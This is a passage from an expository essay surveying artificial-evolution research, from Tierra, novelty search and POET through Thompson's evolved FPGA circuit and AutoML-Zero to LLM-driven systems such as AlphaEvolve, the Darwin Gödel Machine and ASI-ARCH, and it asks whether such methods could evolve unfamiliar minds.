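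Evolution continued after the first copiers appeared. On a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s, programs that copied themselves a couple of bytes at a time gave way to programs that used the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory. As in Tierra, the improvements were in copying. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such a world could eventually produce.

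### Novelty search

A search can also have an explicit score without having a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed rewarding candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. They compare the usual method, which rewards progress towards a goal, to trying to pull your fingers straight out of a Chinese finger trap, which loosens only when you push them together first.

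In their main test, an evolving neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious fitness function is how close the robot gets to the exit. As *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains, the harder mazes contain dead ends that lie close to the exit. Robots that enter these dead ends score well. The correct route first leads away from the exit, so robots that start along it score badly and die out, and the population gets stuck in a dead end.

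Novelty search ignores the exit and scores a robot by how far it finishes from the places where others finished:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

The d's are the distances to the k nearest of those places. If k is 3 and the distances are 1, 2 and 3 metres, the novelty is 2. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, another robot that finishes there has a novelty close to zero. The search moves on to other parts of the maze and eventually reaches the exit. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, this search produced successful robots after significantly fewer trials than the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. It also evolved two-legged walkers that got significantly further than walkers selected for the distance they covered.

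Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to produce complexity as well, because there are only so many simple ways to behave, and once a search has tried those, anything new has to be more complicated. But more complicated behaviour need not be more intelligent. A maze also has a limited number of places to finish, so a search that keeps looking for new ones will eventually reach the exit. Novelty search kept its advantage when Lehman and Stanley described behaviour in more detail, but an intelligent agent might behave in vastly more ways than any maze allows. Most of those ways are useless, and someone still has to decide which differences in behaviour count.

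### POET, which evolves problems and solvers together

Novelty search still takes place in a fixed world, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) thought would eventually limit it. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, they argued that no amount of competition at one fixed task, such as Go, would produce an AI that can also write poetry and invent mathematics. Their program, POET, therefore changes the tasks as well.

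POET begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. It evolves obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough surfaces, and each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. An evolution strategy adjusts the network's weights. When a walker can nearly complete its course, POET may make altered copies of the course, and it keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also regularly tests walkers on other courses, and a walker that does better on a course than the current one replaces it there.

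Wang and colleagues ran POET three times with 20 active courses, for up to 25,200 rounds. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. To test whether the detours mattered, they chose five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. A walker needed 230 points to pass. The best of five attempts at each course scored between 14 and 40, because the walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, where they could not lose points by falling.

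They also tried training walkers on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target. This often worked for the easiest of POET's difficult courses but failed on the harder ones, even with as much computation as POET used. Skills learned on one kind of course were sometimes needed on another, and nobody could have known this in advance.

The comparison favours POET somewhat, because the researchers selected courses it had already solved. If they had chosen the courses in advance, POET might never have produced them. POET isn't a method for solving a predetermined problem, such as how to build an intelligent machine.

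POET's world is also limited. A handful of numbers, such as the width of the gaps, fully describe each obstacle course, and each number has a maximum. The walker's body and the layout of its network never change. A run could produce increasingly strange courses, but none that gave a walker a reason to count, plan a week ahead or talk to another walker. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, reports that the original also had trouble balancing creativity against optimisation.

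### How researchers measure open-endedness

Researchers do not fully agree on how to define open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports this disagreement and says that some measures make sense only in Avida. *TerraLingua* (2026), which concerns agents built on language models, cites many competing criteria and a dispute over whether open-endedness differs from creativity.

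Part of the difficulty is that no finite run can show that a process would continue forever. Researchers have to measure something else, and each choice has its own blind spot. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, for instance, use what they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = bits per byte from the frequencies of the bytes − bits per byte after compression

Random bytes have about 8 bits each by the first measure and can't be compressed, so they score close to zero. A memory full of copies of one program made of 64 different bytes has 6 bits per byte by the first measure and almost none after compression, so it scores close to 6. The score is therefore good at detecting a takeover by a self-copying program. But it would stay high if that program filled the memory forever and nothing new evolved.

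*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty with a neural network that compares images. The score is 1 minus the greatest similarity between the current picture of a simulation and any earlier picture. Unlike high-order entropy, this score detects change over time. However, it depends on which differences the network detects, and a pattern may look different without any change in what it can do.

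The disagreement is therefore partly about what people want from evolution. A stream of new patterns can satisfy someone who wants endless variety. A more relevant measure of whether intelligence could evolve would be how many different problems the organisms can solve, and whether that number keeps rising. POET comes closest to measuring this, though only for obstacle courses.

### Evolving cellular automata in 2026

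Some of the most recent work uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) evolved 30 of these grids at once. In each, three to seven neural networks compete for territory. Every network controls the cells it occupies, attacks and defends at the borders, and learns by gradient descent to hold more territory.

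A second process selects among the worlds, scoring each by how much its behaviour differs from that of past worlds and how different it looks from the others in the current population. Every five rounds, altered copies of high-scoring worlds replace the lowest-scoring quarter. The copies keep everything their networks have learned.

Over 500 rounds, the worlds produced rotating spirals, small shapes that glide across the grid, blobs that move while keeping a stable outer edge, and clusters that shoot out smaller clusters, which settle elsewhere. Worlds with fixed settings turned into noise, and worlds with randomly chosen settings produced simple repeating cycles. The average score fell at first, then rose steadily through the run.

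The rising score is weak evidence of open-endedness, because selection favoured that very score. Berdica and colleagues also measured something that selection did not reward directly:

effective complexity = H × (1 − L)

The score is H × (1 − L), where H is how varied the grid is and L is how poorly it compresses, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A uniform grid scores zero because it has no variety, and pure noise scores zero because it does not compress. If H and L are both 0.7, the score is 0.21, which is about the average the evolved worlds reached. They stayed near that level, which Berdica and colleagues present as a success because the worlds avoided both frozen order and noise. But if open-ended evolution means growing complexity, a steady score looks more like variety at a constant level. None of the patterns solved a problem, although Berdica and colleagues hope that similar ones could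 eventually carry out computations.

*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) reports a similar result in Lenia, a cellular automaton whose cells vary smoothly. Ranking the patterns against one another on several measures at once produced a diverse population. The paper suggests only that this "may enable" sustained innovation and acknowledges that most artificial systems fall short of biology.

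### Why evolution levels off

The explanation with the best experimental support for why evolution in computers hasn't gone further is that the environments offer too few challenges. Evolution in Avida found the hardest function only when easier ones were also rewarded, and POET's walkers reached their best performance only because the courses changed. In Tierra, the only problems programs faced were other programs, so the ability to do arithmetic would just have made a program longer and slower to copy.

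Other organisms can make an environment richer, as Tierra's parasites did, but this doesn't always last. Lehman and Stanley list several ways evolutionary arms races stall. Both sides may settle into mediocre strategies, cycle through the same strategies without improving, or become so unequal that competing no longer improves either one.

Selection for complexity may also be weak, or even negative. Lehman and Stanley cite biologists, including Gould, who think that complexity in nature increases mostly by accident, and that strong selection can prevent it by removing departures from a good design. Tierra partly fits this idea, since many of its successful programs became shorter. When Ray gave larger programs extra processor time, they usually grew to several hundred instructions and stopped, though one run passed 23,000. He doesn't report that these larger programs could do anything new,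 so rewarding size is probably not enough.

The runs may also have been too small. A population in the Avida study executed about 11 billion instructions. Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems in evolution performed 10⁴¹ operations, about 10³¹ times as many. But a lack of computation does not explain why a small world stops changing long before its run ends. One experiment in *Computational Life* executed about three billion instructions per second, fast enough to complete Ray's run of 15 billion in five seconds. It produced a good self-copier after about 180 billion instructions, and later copiers remained broadly similar.

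More computation would help most if people used it to simulate richer worlds. These take a lot of computation because every organism needs a more detailed environment and a longer life in which to use its abilities. The programming language matters too. Ray designed Tierra's language so that mutations would often leave a working program, because in ordinary machine code almost any change breaks the program. Knierim and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a good way to reproduce in such systems what sex and gene transfer do in living things.

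### The distance from general intelligence

The most capable results so far are an Avida program that copies itself and performs all nine logic functions, and a POET neural network that walks over obstacles. The Avida program had 83 instructions, or about 390 bits of information. The POET network had 80 units between input and output, while a fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons. Both systems were too small to contain a general intelligence, however well evolution worked.

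The gap is therefore mainly evidence of the experiments' shortcomings. We would expect these runs to fail whether a mind could evolve in a computer with 10³⁰ operations or could never evolve in one, so their failure doesn't help us decide between the two views.

The results are evidence against the idea that copying, mutation and competition alone are enough to make complexity keep growing. Ray hoped for something like that in 1991, and no system without a language model has clearly achieved it since. This makes it less likely that a mind will soon evolve by accident in a simple digital world. The results are much weaker evidence about a large, varied world built for the purpose, because nobody has run one.

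## Whether evolved designs have unfamiliar structure

Systems far too small to think can still show what evolution builds when nobody dictates the design. Researchers have analyzed an electronic circuit that evolved on a chip, learning programs that evolved from basic arithmetic, and small neural networks that people bred by choosing among the pictures the networks produced. "Unfamiliar" can mean unlike anything engineers build or unlike a brain, and a design can easily fit one meaning but not the other.

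### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a computer can rearrange by rewriting the chip's memory. He used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 4,096 cells. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and can perform any logic function of two inputs. Configuring a cell took 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

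The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none. A cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, and one cycle of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random strings. In each generation the best circuit survived unchanged, and the other 49 were offspring of the better ones, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. He loaded every circuit onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. His earlier experiments failed because he had checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise the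 score.

No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for rare spikes. These disappeared around generation 4,100, after about 200,000 tests. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. One had an output that was connected to nothing, and fixing it severely damaged performance. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. A later simulation of the same logic gates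 did not reproduce the circuit's behaviour.

Thompson's evolved circuit is full of feedback loops and has no obvious modules. Human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't work out what it would do. Evolution can work without these restrictions because it selects designs by their measured results. Thompson found the lack of modules unsurprising, since nothing in his method favoured them.

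This is the best-known example of an alien design, but it is alien mainly to engineers. The cells were made for digital logic, but in the evolved circuit they act as amplifiers with continuously varying voltages, with signals circulating in loops and no central clock. Much of that description fits a nervous system better than an ordinary digital chip.

Much of the circuit's strangeness also comes from the silicon. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* explains that circuits tested in the real world can exploit features of their surroundings that no experimenter specified. A program that evolves in software has far fewer such features to exploit, because chip designers work hard to keep the hardware's physics from affecting the results.

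### The price of using everything

The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he loaded the best circuit onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

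For *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same modern model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles per second, a spread of about 6%. Because supposedly identical chips can differ this much, an evolved circuit that relies on exact delays in one chip could easily fail in another.

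Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. This would rule out circuits that depend on the quirks of one chip. It would not necessarily produce a conventional design, since a tangle of feedback loops might also be robust.

According to Whitley and colleagues, this line of research stalled when the manufacturer discontinued the chip and the makers of other FPGAs kept their configuration formats secret. Other researchers blamed the difficulty of scaling up the experiments. After programmers reverse-engineered a newer chip, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reported a tone discriminator evolved on it. According to the paper, earlier attempts on modern hardware had solved only very basic tasks. The new experiment repeats a problem from the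 1990s, so it doesn't show what structure would evolve for a harder one.

### Learning programs built from arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved programs that learn. Each program has three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict outputs an answer for an example, and Learn receives the right answer and can change the memory. A program's score is how well Predict does on new examples after training. The programs were built from 65 operations of the kind taught before calculus, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. No operation computed a gradient, so a program could use gradient descent only by combining simpler operations.

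Random search in this space found only one acceptable program in 10 million for fitting a straight-line relationship, and acceptable programs for other simple tasks could be as rare as one in a trillion. Real and Liang (2020), in a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, say that evolution can be tens of thousands of times faster than random search here.

The main experiments used 10,000 processor cores and generally ran for five days. Real and colleagues give the speed as 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core. At that rate, a five-day run would get through 9 to 43 trillion programs, including duplicates that the system recognised and did not retest.

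Evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network and backpropagation to train it, but the researchers had made the answer much easier to find. A hidden two-layer network produced the data, and the programs could use only the operations that such a network and its training require. The Predict function had exactly three lines and three permitted operations, and the solution used each operation once. Ignoring which memory addresses each line reads and writes, there are only 3³ = 27 ways to fill those lines.

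Learn had nine lines and eight permitted operations. A later experiment allowed 58 operations, which would give (58/8)⁹, or about 55 million, times as many ways to fill the same nine lines. The result shows that evolution can assemble backpropagation from its parts, but it gives little evidence about whether a less restricted search would produce it.

The evolved version contains a shortcut that textbook backpropagation does not. Ordinary backpropagation adjusts a weight in the second layer using how strongly the unit feeding that weight responded. The evolved program uses only whether the unit was on, which it had already computed for another purpose.

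### What evolved with more freedom

In the later experiment, Real and colleagues allowed all 58 operations in Predict and Learn and replaced the artificial data with small photographs and handwritten digits. The programs had to tell two classes of image apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a standard two-layer network on new pairs of classes. After tuning, the best evolved program classified 84.1% of photographs correctly, compared with 82.2% for the network and 77.7% for a simple linear method.

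That program has no threshold units at all. It makes two noisy copies of the input, a and b, and computes

output = Σ aᵢWᵢⱼbⱼ

where Wᵢⱼ is a learned weight for each pair of input numbers and the sum runs over all pairs. It therefore multiplies inputs by one another, somewhat as attention in a transformer multiplies activities, which neurons could do only awkwardly. In this respect evolution did move away from the brain. It did not move away from what engineers already knew, because they had used such products before.

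The program's other useful features were also known methods. It adds up the weights from every training step, and removing this lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points. It also scales each gradient to the same length, which added 1.2 points. The noise added only 0.2. Real and Liang wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

The toolkit still ruled out many possibilities. Programs handled one example at a time and had no loops, so evolution had to discover each additional layer of a network separately. Programs also could not represent convolutional networks. Real and colleagues tried to avoid human bias, but they acknowledge that these choices bias the search.

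The choice of tasks also mattered. A third set of experiments started with a working neural network and used evolution to adapt it to different conditions.

| Change in the task | What evolved | Runs in which it evolved | Runs without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Noise added to the units | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | Learning steps that shrink over time | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
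| Ten classes instead of two | Step size calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Engineers already used the first two methods, although evolution implemented the second in an odd way. One program repeatedly replaces its step size with the arctangent of that number, so 0.37 becomes 0.354, then 0.341. The third method is the most interesting for this question because Real and colleagues don't know why it helps. It suggests evolution can reliably find something people don't understand, though the method is a small adjustment to a familiar network.

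Researchers may also have overlooked some unfamiliar mechanisms. They interpreted the programs in these last experiments by looking for pieces of code that recurred in separate runs, so a strange solution that evolved only once would have been harder to notice.

Some evolved programs depended on accidents, as Thompson's circuit did. One used the length of a list of numbers as its step size, because that length happened to work well for the small images used in the search. On larger images, the length was no longer a good step size, and performance could drop dramatically until the researchers replaced the calculation by hand with an adjustable constant.

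### Two networks that draw the same skull

Evolved networks are not always tangled. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same pictures, some bred by people and others trained by gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley, who proposed novelty search, are among the co-authors.

The bred networks came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 images at a time and let them choose the parents of the next generation. A small neural network drew each image. It received the position of a point and its distance from the centre, and returned the colour at that point. Evolution changed the weights, added units and connections, and set each unit's response to a function such as a sine or a bell curve. Visitors had no set goal, and often began with one kind of picture and ended with another.

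Kumar and colleagues took the network that generates one of the pictures, a skull, and rewrote it as ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers but random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture until its skull looked the same.

The input is a position in the picture, so each unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contains many more, most of them irregular patches, and its patterns become symmetric only in the final layer.

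A single unit is enough to create symmetry. A unit that computes e^(−x²), where x is the horizontal position measured from the middle, gives the same result for x = 1 and x = −1, about 0.37. Anything built on that unit alone will be the same on both sides. A network without such a shared component has to generate each side separately, and the two have to match.

Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others. To test for this, the researchers gradually changed one weight at a time. In the bred network this could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions.

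The researchers also looked for other explanations, but the pattern held for two other Picbreeder images, for networks with a standard type of unit, and for changes in random directions that altered many weights at once. The paper shows weight changes that present each network at its best, but the researchers published the full set.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the distinction in terms of causes. Two networks can give the same outputs in ordinary use but respond differently when someone intervenes on their internal workings, so testing the outputs alone would never reveal the difference.

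### Why the evolved skull is the tidy one

Here the evolved network is the one people find easy to understand. Its ancestors became symmetric between 20 and 36 generations into the lineage, long before anything looked like a skull, and later versions built on that symmetry. People tend to like regular patterns, so their choices probably favoured networks with symmetry near the start.

Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the lack of a fixed goal may affect a network's structure more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

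The comparison is also not entirely even. The bred network started small and grew one unit or connection at a time. Gradient descent could not reproduce the skull with that sparse wiring, so the second network used a layered version of it, with many more connections available from the start. The second network could therefore spread its computation across connections that the bred network had never used.

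### What a skull can tell us about language models

The skull networks show that a network can perform perfectly without having an orderly internal structure, but not how common this is in large models. Each network learned a single picture, and gradient descent was given the correct colour for every point it would be tested on. A language model is trained on many versions of the same idea, which strongly favours storing the idea once if that helps with all of them.

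Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence from larger models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general procedure, or enough separate ones to cover the common cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

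Looking inside models gives better evidence. Researchers found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates, and that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules. Both findings are signs of fracture, but human brains also use shortcuts, so untidy methods alone do not make a model unlike a brain.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) tested how far models with up to 1.4 billion parameters separate a word's part of speech and grammatical role from the word itself. It found that their representations are, in the words of its title, "both abstract and holistic". This result fits neither a model that fully separates grammar from words nor one that stores every case separately.

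Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where examples are scarce. A model's success there is evidence against a severe version of that worry, but it does not show that the model's internals are well organized, since a strong enough system could succeed despite considerable duplication.

### What made the designs unfamiliar

The experiments differ in what evolution could change and in what earned a candidate offspring.

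| Experiment | Building blocks | What selection favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Physical cells, wired freely | Telling two tones apart | A tangle of loops that relies on the chip's physics |
| AutoML-Zero, restricted | Only the operations a neural network needs | Matching a hidden neural network | A two-layer network with backpropagation |
| AutoML-Zero, freer | 58 mathematical operations | Classifying small images | A known combination of methods without threshold units |
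| Picbreeder | Smooth and symmetric functions | Whatever visitors liked | An orderly network with separate features |

Thompson's building blocks had unplanned side effects, and he scored only the output, so a circuit could use any method that worked. AutoML-Zero's operations do exactly what they are defined to do, and people use many of them to write learning algorithms, so it is not surprising that evolution combined them in ways people recognised. Picbreeder's functions made symmetry easy to produce, and its visitors then selected for it.

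A search that can only rearrange neural network layers will find only neural networks, so someone who wanted to evolve a mind unlike a brain would need other building blocks. But building blocks unlike existing methods make good candidates rarer, and AutoML-Zero already had to search spaces where as few as one program in a trillion worked.

### Whether unfamiliar structure survives harder tasks

Harder and more varied tasks remove at least one kind of strangeness, dependence on accidents. When Real and colleagues scored programs on a single task from the hidden network, evolution wrote the right weights into the program. When they used up to 100 tasks that needed different weights, the program had to learn them. Larger images showed that the step size had been right only by coincidence, and testing a circuit on more chips and at more temperatures would show whether it works in only one place.

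It is less clear what replaces the accidents. The contravariance principle predicts that systems will become more alike as tasks get harder, but its theorems cover only layered networks with few spare units. The two skull networks show why the limit on spare units matters. They do the same job, but the one with many redundant patterns has a different internal structure.

A long search may also favour order, because later improvements have to build on earlier ones. A random change to the skull bred in Picbreeder usually leaves a recognisable skull, while a change to the trained one usually spoils it. If one mutation in ten leaves the rest of an orderly design intact, but only one in 1,000 does so in a tangled design, the tangled design will need about 100 times as many trials to find each improvement that does no damage elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect that easily adapted designs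 will take over in open-ended evolution. But people did the selecting in Picbreeder, so it is weak evidence that an automatic search would favour order.

Even if large evolved minds had to be orderly, they would not have to be organised like brains. A program made of separate, reusable parts can be very orderly without neurons, layers or threshold units. None of these experiments tested that possibility on a hard problem. The circuit separated two tones, the best learning program sorted pictures into two classes, and each Picbreeder network drew one image.

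## What changes when language models propose the mutations

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, but in newer systems a language model writes the changes. The model has learned from a lot of human code, so its edits are far more likely than random ones to produce a program that runs. A test still scores each new version, and selection still determines which versions have offspring.

### How the method works

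Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system of this kind, which they built at Google DeepMind. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that returns a score. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent program from an archive, along with a few other good programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
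3. The model replies with an edit, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit and scores the new program, starting with quick tests that weed out obvious failures.
5. The new program and its score go into the archive.

In one illustration, the program trains an image classifier that is 86.2% accurate. The language model rewrites the relevant lines to use six processing blocks instead of three and a different training method, meant to prevent overfitting.

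AlphaEvolve's archive is partly based on MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into boxes by how they behave and keeps the best one in each box. An archive that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill with near-copies. With the boxes, a program with a mediocre score but an unusual approach can survive long enough to have better descendants.

A small example shows why informed edits succeed more often than random ones. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 as the largest so far and updates that value whenever it meets a larger number. Given −3, −5 and −2, it wrongly returns 0. It should start with the first number in the list instead. If the program has 20 symbols and the language has 50, there are 20 × 49 = 980 ways to change one symbol. If only one of them fixes the program, a random search needs about 980 tries. A language model that sees the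 failed test may recognise a common mistake and fix it in, say, one try out of five. When a repair takes two changes at once, there are about 456,000 possibilities, so knowing what to look for helps much more.

Selection can add at most a bit or two of information per test, but the language model's training adds information too. Raising the chance from one in 980 to one in five provides log₂(980/5), or about 7.6 bits, that selection doesn't have to supply.

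### AlphaEvolve's results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It was the first improvement in 56 years among methods of this type that also extend to larger matrices. Evolution improved a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, and after 15 successive edits the program found the 48-multiplication method.

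Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, up from the previous record of 592. The results were clearly worse when the researchers turned off evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, so the model's knowledge alone did not explain AlphaEvolve's performance.

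The system has also sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, which write its edits. It found a better way to divide up one calculation, which made that calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a feedback loop, but a weak one, since halving the training time would take about 69 such improvements.

*AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's account of the system's first year in use, reports that engineers now regularly use it to design chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says one of its circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of chips. Like Thompson's tone detector, the circuit is unfamiliar to engineers, but the company doesn't describe it. An odd circuit also need not change the structure of the AI that runs on the chip.

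The method also works outside Google. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several similar open-source systems, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### What the edits change

A better score can come from a new idea or from adjusting the numbers in an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents, across five language models and 16 tasks. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of edit. Changes to a program's structure made up roughly a tenth of the edits, but each was more likely to raise the score.

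About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines that an ancestor had already deleted. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

Pelleriti and colleagues checked how much the later edits had achieved by taking programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and tuning only their numerical settings, with 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best one that evolution had found by the end of the run. Much of the later progress was therefore tuning, which a simpler method could have done. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, while AlphaEvolve's took thousands of samples from the model, so a longer search might produce more new structure.

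### A coding agent that edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same method to the program that makes the edits. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests.

The search started with one coding agent, made of a language model and two simple tools. At each step, an agent from the archive studies the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The copy enters the archive if it can still edit code. Better agents are more likely to be chosen as parents, especially if they have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

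After 80 steps, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Progress slowed early when the original agent did all the editing, and it was also weaker when each new agent could descend only from the latest one. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so a search that always kept the better version would have discarded that lineage.

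*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. A mediocre agent therefore gets credit if it leads to better ones, much as a harmful mutation in Avida led to the hardest logic function.

All this evolution took place around a language model whose architecture and weights stayed the same. The agents learned to view files a few lines at a time, make several attempts at a problem, and choose the best one. These improvements also helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work, partly because of the computation it would take. They also set the rules of selection, so this is a case of the breeder scenario.

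### AI agents that search for new architectures

A few projects let AI agents change the architecture. The largest is ASI-ARCH, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. ASI-ARCH searches for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every pair of words, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it after each word, so the work only doubles. Because this summary carries information forward from earlier words, a network with linear attention is somewhat more like a brain than a transformer is.

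In ASI-ARCH, one AI agent proposes a design and writes the code, another trains the network, and a third analyses the result. The system tested 1,773 designs as networks of 20 million parameters, each taking about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and 1,350 of them beat the starting design, DeltaNet. When about 150 of those were tested at 340 million parameters, 105 beat the best existing designs under the same conditions, so most of the gains held at 17 times the size. Xu and colleagues then trained five of the designs at 1.3 billion parameters.

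| Design | Designed by | Average accuracy on 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | People | 50.46% |
| DeltaNet | People | 51.04% |
| Weakest of the five finalists | AI | 51.11% |
| Mamba2 | People | 51.38% |
| Best of the five finalists | AI | 52.01% |

The best AI design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, almost three times Mamba2's gain, but these differences are small. Gated DeltaNet comes last in this comparison, although its designers presented it as an improvement on Mamba2. This suggests that a difference of half a point in either direction may be due to chance. The finalists also trained more slowly than DeltaNet and used about 40 to 100% more memory.

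All five are variants of known designs. They use two techniques that were already common, sending information along several parallel paths and using learned gates to control how much each path contributes. The system had a library of about 150 ideas from 100 human papers. A language model classified the origins of each design's parts and attributed 51.7% to this library, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments, and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, the original share was only 6.6%. Those designs mostly used gates and convolutions, and rarely used anything exotic, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

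Outsiders do not seem to have reproduced the winning designs, although the code is public. Xu and colleagues ran a shorter version of the search twice with a different language model, and the two runs improved at nearly the same rate. That supports the method more than any particular architecture. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same gain, nearly three times Mamba2's, and a library of the same size, so it appears to be the same result rather than a second confirmation.

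A newer search used much stronger agents. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra backgrounds in different fields, such as Bayesian statistics and the theory of dynamical systems. The team had only 80 attempts, so it had to choose carefully which agent went next. The rule was to pick the agent with the highest value of

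r + c√(ln T / n)

where r is the agent's average recent success, n is how many recent attempts it has had, T is the total for the whole team, and c sets how much to favour agents with few attempts. If c is 0.1 and T is 40, an agent with an average success of 0.05 from ten attempts scores about 0.11. An agent that has failed in both of its two attempts scores about 0.14 and goes next.

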